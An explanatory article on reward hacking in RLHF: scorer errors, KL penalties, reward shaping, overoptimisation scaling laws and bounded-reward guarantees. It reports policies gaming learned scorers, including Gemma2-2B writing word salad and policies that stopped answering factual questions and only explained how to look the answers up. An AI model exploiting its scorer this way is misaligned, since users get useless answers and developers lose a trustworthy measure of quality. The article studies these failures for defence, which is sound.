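# How Agents Exploit Learned Reward Models, and When Reward Shaping Helps

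## Learned scorers, true quality and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward. The agent's rule for producing outputs is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make outputs that earned a high reward more probable. In classic problems, someone can write down a rule for the reward, such as one point for every moment a pole stays balanced on a cart. Nobody can write down such a rule for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, so developers train a second model to predict how good an output is and use its predictions as the reward. This second model is called a learned scorer, or a reward model when it learns from human preferences. The number it gives an output is the proxy score. The developers want true quality, which is how good the output is by the standard that the scorer stands in for, as people, tests or a stronger judge outside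 the training would estimate it.

Proxy score and true quality can diverge sharply. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer from Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, after training against a reward model. When a user asked for an introduction slide and an overview slide for a talk on computer chips in aerospace and defence, the answer began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm" and went on to nebulae and celestial gardens. It uses the vocabulary of an impressive technical answer but has almost no meaning. In another run, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas, and the policy wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling without comparing any prices.

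Both answers are examples of exploitation, more often called reward hacking, in which a policy raises its proxy score through the scorer's errors without raising true quality. Researchers also use the term overoptimisation when true quality falls as training continues, usually after an initial rise.

### Why train a scorer that makes mistakes

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the need for human preference data by asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were competent. A question about who is president has a right answer, but no fact determines which poem is better, so the only way to compare them is to ask people which they prefer.

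Asking people about every output is impractical. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe true preferences as expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe much later work followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers that all need scores, and a learned scorer can supply them quickly. Where a program can check the result, as with a maths problem with a known answer or code with tests, developers now often reward the policy for passing the check. Learned scorers remain the usual choice for taste, tone and helpfulness.

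A scorer's errors matter more when optimisation changes the kind of answers it scores. Fu and colleagues' reward model put about 70% of held-out pairs of answers in the right order, which is useful when the answers resemble those it was trained on. But Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where a superficial feature can dominate the score. Training on ordinary answers does little to teach a scorer to mark down mentions of celestial gardens in a talk about chips.

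### The training loop

The procedure for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers assemble prompts with two answers each and ask raters which answer they prefer, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. They then fit the scorer to these preferences. The scorer is typically a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

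The link between the raters' choices and that number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The model holds that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points gives 88%. Fitting the scorer means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one) over all the pairs.

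This formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, changes none of the predicted preferences. A score of 3 can therefore belong to a poor answer to one question and an excellent answer to another. Widening an already large lead also barely changes the loss, which is 0.007 when the preferred answer is 5 points ahead and 0.0003 when it is 8 points ahead. The comparisons therefore provide much more information about which of two similar answers is better than about how high the best scores should go.

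Reinforcement learning begins once the scorer has been fitted. The policy starts as a copy of a model that can already follow instructions. It generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the scorer rates each answer. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the better-rated answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers from the updated policy. In the standard version, the scorer stays fixed while the policy changes.

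Most studies of exploitation update the policy with one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate model, the critic, to predict the reward, then raises the probability of outputs that score above the prediction, limiting the size of each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

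The loop does not depend on text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the same steps, from the Bradley-Terry scorer onwards, with a diffusion model as the policy, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

### The KL penalty

Developers rarely let the policy pursue the proxy score alone. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the KL divergence: the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Training then maximises

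E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over prompts and sampled answers, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy. The number β sets the price of departure.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. The two terms combine into the logarithm of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). Scale that product by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the scaled product, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

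π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The policy stays close to the reference when β is large, and as β shrinks it comes to depend almost entirely on the score.

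The same formula shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose the reference policy would produce a particular nonsense answer once in a million tries, and the scorer wrongly rates it above everything else. With β at 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points would make that answer as common as all the ordinary answers combined. Capping the reward limits how large this lead can be.

Real training runs usually stop before reaching this optimum, so the formula better describes the direction of training than its result. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, though many developers turn it off when training models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

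### Two meanings of reward shaping

Besides penalising distance, developers can alter the reward itself without retraining the scorer. "Reward shaping" covers two quite different ways of doing so.

In the older sense, reward shaping means adding a bonus for progress. A maths solver might earn one point for a correct final answer and a smaller bonus for each sound step, assigned by a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates each step of a solution. The bonus makes learning easier when the final reward is rare, but it also gives the agent another source of reward to pursue. A theorem specifies a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged.

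In the newer sense, which dominates the RLHF literature, shaping means applying a function to the proxy score before the policy receives it. Clipping replaces scores beyond a limit with the limit itself, and a ceiling is a clip on the upper side only. Thresholding bases the reward on whether the score passes a set level, so scoring further above that level adds nothing. A sigmoid makes the reward level off gradually at high scores, until further increases add almost nothing, which is called saturation. Rescaling only shifts and stretches the scores. Centring subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, usually one generated by the reference policy, and developers often apply it before one of the other functions.

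The table applies these functions to five answers with proxy scores of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 8. In this example, scores in the run so far have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2, a minimum of −2 and a maximum of 8, and the reference answer scores 1. All the functions except the threshold appear, with small variations, in Fu and colleagues' work.

| Transform | Rule | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
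| Ceiling | min(r, 5) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Clip | limit r to mean ± 1 s.d. | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold | 1 if r ≥ 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean and s.d. rescaling | (r − 1) / 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Min-max rescaling | (r + 2) / 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Centring alone | r − 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − 1) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
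| Centred log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 1) | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.001 |

The last two columns matter most for exploitation. Suppose the answer with a score of 3 is good and the answer with a score of 8 is word salad. Switching from the good answer to the word salad raises the reward by 5 without shaping, 2 under the ceiling, 0.12 under the centred sigmoid, and 0 under the clip or the threshold. No row ranks the good answer above the word salad, because none of these functions reverses the order of two scores. Shaping doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes, but it changes how much the policy gains by exploiting them. A strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

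Rescaling has less effect than its place in the table suggests. In the formula for the best policy, halving every score is equivalent to doubling β, and subtracting a constant has no effect because Z(x) absorbs it. GRPO cancels both changes because it standardises the scores within each group. An answer that scored far above the rest before rescaling is proportionally just as far above them afterwards.

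Centring alone also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it matters a lot when a curve is applied afterwards. The Bradley-Terry model determines each prompt's scores only up to an additive constant, so a fixed ceiling of 5 may cap every answer to one prompt and none to the next. Subtracting a reference answer's score removes that constant. Because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, its centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the scorer's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference answer, which is why Fu and colleagues call their version Preference as Reward.

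The log-sigmoid saturates at the top in the same way but has no floor, so the penalty for very bad answers keeps growing as they get worse. A threshold instead gives a flat reward on either side of the cutoff, so if every answer in a GRPO group passes, the policy learns nothing from that group.

### Clipping the reward and clipping the ratio

In PPO, "clipping" also refers to a limit on a probability ratio, which is unrelated to the size of the reward. PPO takes several update steps on one batch of answers. At each step, it divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer (a token is a word or piece of a word). It clips this ratio to a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. For example, suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 in an answer that scored higher than the critic predicted. Once the updates raise that probability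 to 0.12, the objective goes flat for that token, and this batch stops pushing its probability higher.

But the next batch starts from the new policy and can raise the token's probability again. Ten batches that each use the full allowance would raise it from 0.10 to about 0.62. Ratio clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves, whereas clipping the reward limits what the policy can gain by moving that far. Fu and colleagues' standard settings for the runs that produced the aerospace answer included both a ratio clip of 0.2 and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005.

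## Measuring exploitation with a simulated human judge

Researchers need to estimate a policy's true quality at many stages of training to find where it stops improving and starts exploiting its reward model. Human raters could provide these estimates, but the differences between neighbouring stages are small, so each stage would need many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check the results. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

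### The experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the InstructGPT prompts and models. Their gold scorer was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written answers. A policy wrote two answers to a prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

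They then optimised against each proxy scorer in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter scorer picked "A sponge" from 10 answers by the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and only averaging over many prompts produces the smooth curve.

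### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

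Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods and between scorers. A larger α means a faster early rise, and a larger β means that the gains run out sooner. (This β has nothing to do with the β that sets the price of the KL penalty.)

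The team chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new results well. The law for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small changes to the policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Gao and colleagues think that ordinary noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and that the later fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the scorer's training data. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise with the same variance, both following a bell curve, half of any gain in proxy score would be real on average, so more optimisation would still help. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the scorer may go on rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The bell-curve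 argument would also fail if the scorer made rare but very large errors.

### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

For a realistic example, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gave about 10 nats as the KL divergence that reinforcement learning typically reached before true quality began to fall. Then d* is √10, or 3.16, its logarithm is 1.15, and α/β must be 2.15. Substituting d* back into the law gives the gold score as a fraction of its peak:

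R(d) / R(d*) = (d/d*) · (1 − log(d/d*)).

The table applies this formula. Its last column assumes the proxy score grows in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues found this roughly true, though they could not fit the proxy score as well as the gold score.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, % of peak | Proxy score, % of its value at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 85 | 50 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 100 | 100 |
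| 20 | 4.47 | 92 | 141 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 61 | 200 |
| 74 | 8.60 | 0 | 272 |

At 74 nats the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score is at its highest.

### What moves the peak

Larger scorers allow more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every scorer size, while β fell smoothly as the scorer grew. Small reductions in β matter because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, a β 10% lower would move the peak from 10 to 16 nats and make it 14% higher.

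More preference data also helped, but scorers of every size were hardly better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas 8,000 different ones helped a lot. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a similar benefit with newer open models. When a scorer trained on 5,000 comparisons picked the best of 64 answers, 42% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

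Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better than the 1.2-billion one and had less to gain. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both policies. They tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a scorer's accuracy on held-out comparisons indicates how much optimisation it can withstand. But Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the more accurate scorer can be the worse one to train against. Their scorers were language models that read two stories and named the better one, some after writing out their reasoning and others directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on held-out stories, but policies trained against the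 direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than its later version with 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy.

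### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones but no better gold scores. The penalty stopped the policy from moving as far, so its effect on gold score was like that of ending training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. PPO already slows the policy's movement by limiting each update, even without the penalty.

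Stopping early can still be valuable. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, and the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, depending on the pairing of policy and scorer. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' account, since the gold score has little chance to fall if the policy stops near the top of the curve. The direct evidence is thin, though. An exploratory run with a looser penalty lost 0.07 standard deviations of gold score after its peak, while runs with tighter penalties lost less than 0.01.

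A flat average can also hide large changes in behaviour. One of the scorers in these experiments, built on Meta's Llama model, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Reinforcement learning against it raised the share of simple factual questions left unanswered from 10% to 67% in one group of policies and from 21% to 98% in the other. Instead of answering, the policies usually explained how to look the answer up.

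### The same curve without a separate scorer

Some training methods skip the scorer altogether. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Developers can substitute this expression into the scorer's training loss, where the constant cancels, and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Because this leaves no separate scorer to query, there might seem to be nothing to exploit.

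Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the results are better evidence for the hump than for the exact formula.

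This happens because comparisons constrain only the answers they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and none involving C. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, the DPO loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

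Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This is likely because the policy here also acts as the scorer, so using a smaller policy also means using a smaller scorer.

Too tight a constraint also keeps the policy well below the quality it could reach. Raychev and colleagues used an online version of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh answers from the current policy. Loosening the constraint fifty-fold from their tightest setting raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings.

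### How much quality the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, they prove that the gain in gold score is at most about

σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold scores and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

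The argument models optimisation as picking the best of several random draws. If answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers scores about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those suit the prompt, so the data can identify the best of about 2pM answers. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits m. Aouad and colleagues also construct a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a constant factor of this bound, even when the preferences are noisy.

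They tested how performance depends on the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxy scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm from this proxy alone. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with the two larger proxies.

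Either version implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. Ten times as much data would also justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences or train any policies, so these predictions still need to be tested with both.

The theory limits how high the gold score can peak but does not explain why it then falls. Under its assumptions, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, so extra optimisation eventually stops helping but never hurts. Real scorers can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, so extra optimisation against them can lower the gold score.

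### The gold scorer is also a model

A gold scorer can reveal only the errors that it doesn't share with the proxy. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and an answer that exploited a mistake common to the two would count as a real improvement. The gold scorer's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human raters disagree with one another and sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The experiment therefore measures how well a small model's preferences match a large model's as a policy is optimized against the small one, and real exploitation could begin earlier than the gold curve indicates.

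Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments show how much a gold judge can miss. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but in one setting it rated the trained policy highly even though 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. A larger judge from the same model family compared the best stories from policies trained by direct judges with the best from policies trained by reasoning judges. It preferred the direct group's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

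Using several unrelated judges reduces the risk. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged two gold scorers built on different model families and checked them against judges from a third family. Those judges agreed with the gold preference on about 86% of test pairs. Drug-design researchers run a related check using control scorers trained on separate data.

### Where to set a cap

The curve explains why capping a reward can work, and why the cap is hard to choose. If the cap is near the proxy score at which true quality peaks, the policy keeps most of its real gains and earns little by raising the proxy score further. In the worked example, a cap that stopped the policy at half the peak's proxy score would still achieve 85% of the possible gain in gold score, while one at twice the peak's proxy score would achieve 61%. If the law holds, it is safer to set the cap too low than too high by the same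 factor.

But the proxy score rises steadily from 2.5 nats to 74, with no bend at 10 to mark the peak. The same thing happens with other kinds of scorer. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Developers have to find the peak with people, tests or a separate judge, and may have to find it again whenever they change the scorer, because a larger scorer or more data moves it.

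There may be no peak in quality to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rates every answer too highly by the same amount. This scorer still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the best of more answers can only help, and a cap would throw away real gains. With other kinds of error, quality can decline from the start, and then no cap above the starting score would be low enough.

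## Rare scoring errors and what a cap on the reward can guarantee

Gao and colleagues warned that their argument about ordinary noise would fail if a scorer made rare but very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if huge errors are not rare enough, some policies have an enormous average proxy score even though they barely differ from the reference policy and are no better than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

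A cap on the reward prevents this failure. Whether it also protects true quality depends on what fraction of the answers that reach the cap are bad.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as the sum of true quality, V, and the scorer's error, X. The tail of X is the probability P(X > x) for large x, when the answers come from the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if

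e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows, and light-tailed otherwise. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and the chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations above its mean is less than one in 10²³. An example of a heavy tail is P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, where one value in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in a billion exceeds 1,000.

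### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

The central theorem is that if proxy scores under the reference policy have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget beats the target.

The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high score t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers then add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)). When the scores have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

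If scores follow the 1/x³ law, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to 0.001% adds the same 15 points but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require about 5,000 nats.

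True quality hardly changes, because the new policy almost always gives its old answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. With heavy-tailed scores, the constant Z(x) in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists and a stronger KL penalty does not help.

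The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the example above, the policy would have to generate about a billion answers to get one that scores above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could still leave room for real improvement.

Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem, at least in theory. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction between normally distributed errors, which do little harm, and power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's, which make higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers.

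Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the scorer is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, and selecting for even higher scores keeps picking mediocre answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both quality and error are light-tailed, but dependence can still stop quality from improving, as in this example. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence is the likely reason Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

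### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. An outlier made Starling's results for random tokens ambiguous, but Llama is a much more realistic reference policy than a random-token generator.

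Samples of this size can miss very rare errors, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best string scored 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. Picking the best of many ordinary answers gains far more score per nat.

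These tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. "Heavy-tailed" is also an idealisation, because a model accepts only finitely many texts as input and its scores therefore have a maximum. The practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that a policy can reach.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also produced heavier tails in an attack that trained a small Qwen model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the answer's token numbers directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, very high scores became more common than a normal curve would predict, and ratings from a separate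 reward model rose and then fell. This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about the reference policy's scores, and these scores came from a policy in training. It does mean that light tails at the start of training are poor evidence that a scorer is safe to optimise against.

### What a bounded reward guarantees

Suppose that shaping keeps every reward between m and M. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. The numerator is at most exp(M/β) and Z is at least exp(m/β), so

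π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp((M − m)/β).

No output can become more than exp((M − m)/β) times as likely as before. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, such as all the answers that ignore the question.

The reward's ceiling matters more than its floor, m, because the reference policy's mean reward can replace m in the formula. This works because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The change extends the guarantee to the log-sigmoid, which has no floor, and tightens it for the centred sigmoid, which gives the reference policy a mean reward of about 0.5. With the centred sigmoid and β at 0.1, no answer can become more than 148 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so a type of nonsense that appeared once in a million answers would still appear less than once in 6,000.

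A bounded reward also makes catastrophic Goodhart impossible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, to limit how much the average of a bounded scoring error can change. The same inequality limits the gain in average reward to (M − m)√(KL/2) for rewards between m and M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference can gain at most 0.1.

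For this to work, developers must bound each answer's reward, not just the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score makes the problem worse. A few enormous scores can then bring the sigmoid's output close to its maximum while barely increasing the KL divergence, so improving the other answers adds little reward.

Bounding the reward can also be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

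### How the guarantee fades

The limit exp((M − m)/β) grows very quickly as β shrinks, and as β goes to zero it no longer guarantees anything. For a reward with a range of 1, the limit is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, about 10⁴³ when β is 0.01, and about 10⁸⁷ when β is 0.005, the coefficient in Fu and colleagues' standard settings.

A strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid does not change which output has the highest reward, so the best policy still concentrates on that output as β goes to zero. Because the sigmoid saturates, this happens at a smaller β. The good answer and the word salad from the earlier table have centred scores of 2 and 7. With β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the word salad's odds against the good answer by 5 × 10²¹ without shaping, but only by 3.3 with a sigmoid. With β at 0.005, even the sigmoid multiplies them by 19 billion.

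*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much true quality a policy loses by training on an imperfect scorer instead of a perfect one. The key term is exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the imperfect scorer is the best policy under the perfect scorer, with each answer's probability multiplied by this term and then rescaled. The same error therefore does much more damage when the penalty is weak. If the scorer overrates an answer by half a point, the term is 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.1.

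They also prove that averaging several scorers brings the policy's true quality closer to what it would be with a perfect scorer, with a gap that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of scorers. The proof assumes that the scorers' errors cancel on average, so it doesn't cover a bias that they all share.

### Where a hard cap leads

A hard cap behaves differently because it creates ties. With a cap at c, all outputs that score at least c earn the same reward, so optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Outputs below the cap earn less, and their share goes to zero as β does. In the limit, the policy becomes

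π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / p if y scores at least c, and 0 otherwise,

where p is the probability that an answer from the reference policy passes. This is the distribution that developers would get by sampling from the reference policy and throwing away every answer that fails. A threshold reward has the same limit. So does best-of-n sampling with a capped score, as n grows, if it breaks ties at random.

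With the reward capped at c, the best policy can make no output more than 1/p times as likely as it is under the reference policy, whatever the value of β, because passing answers alone contribute p · exp(c/β) to Z. If 10% of the reference policy's answers pass, the best policy can make an exploit at most ten times as common, and its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

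This argument needs at least a small KL penalty. Without one, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, including one that gives the same nonsense every time. The cap removes the incentive to prefer nonsense to a good passing answer, but nothing corrects a policy that drifts into nonsense anyway. Practical algorithms may also stop far from the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close to it.

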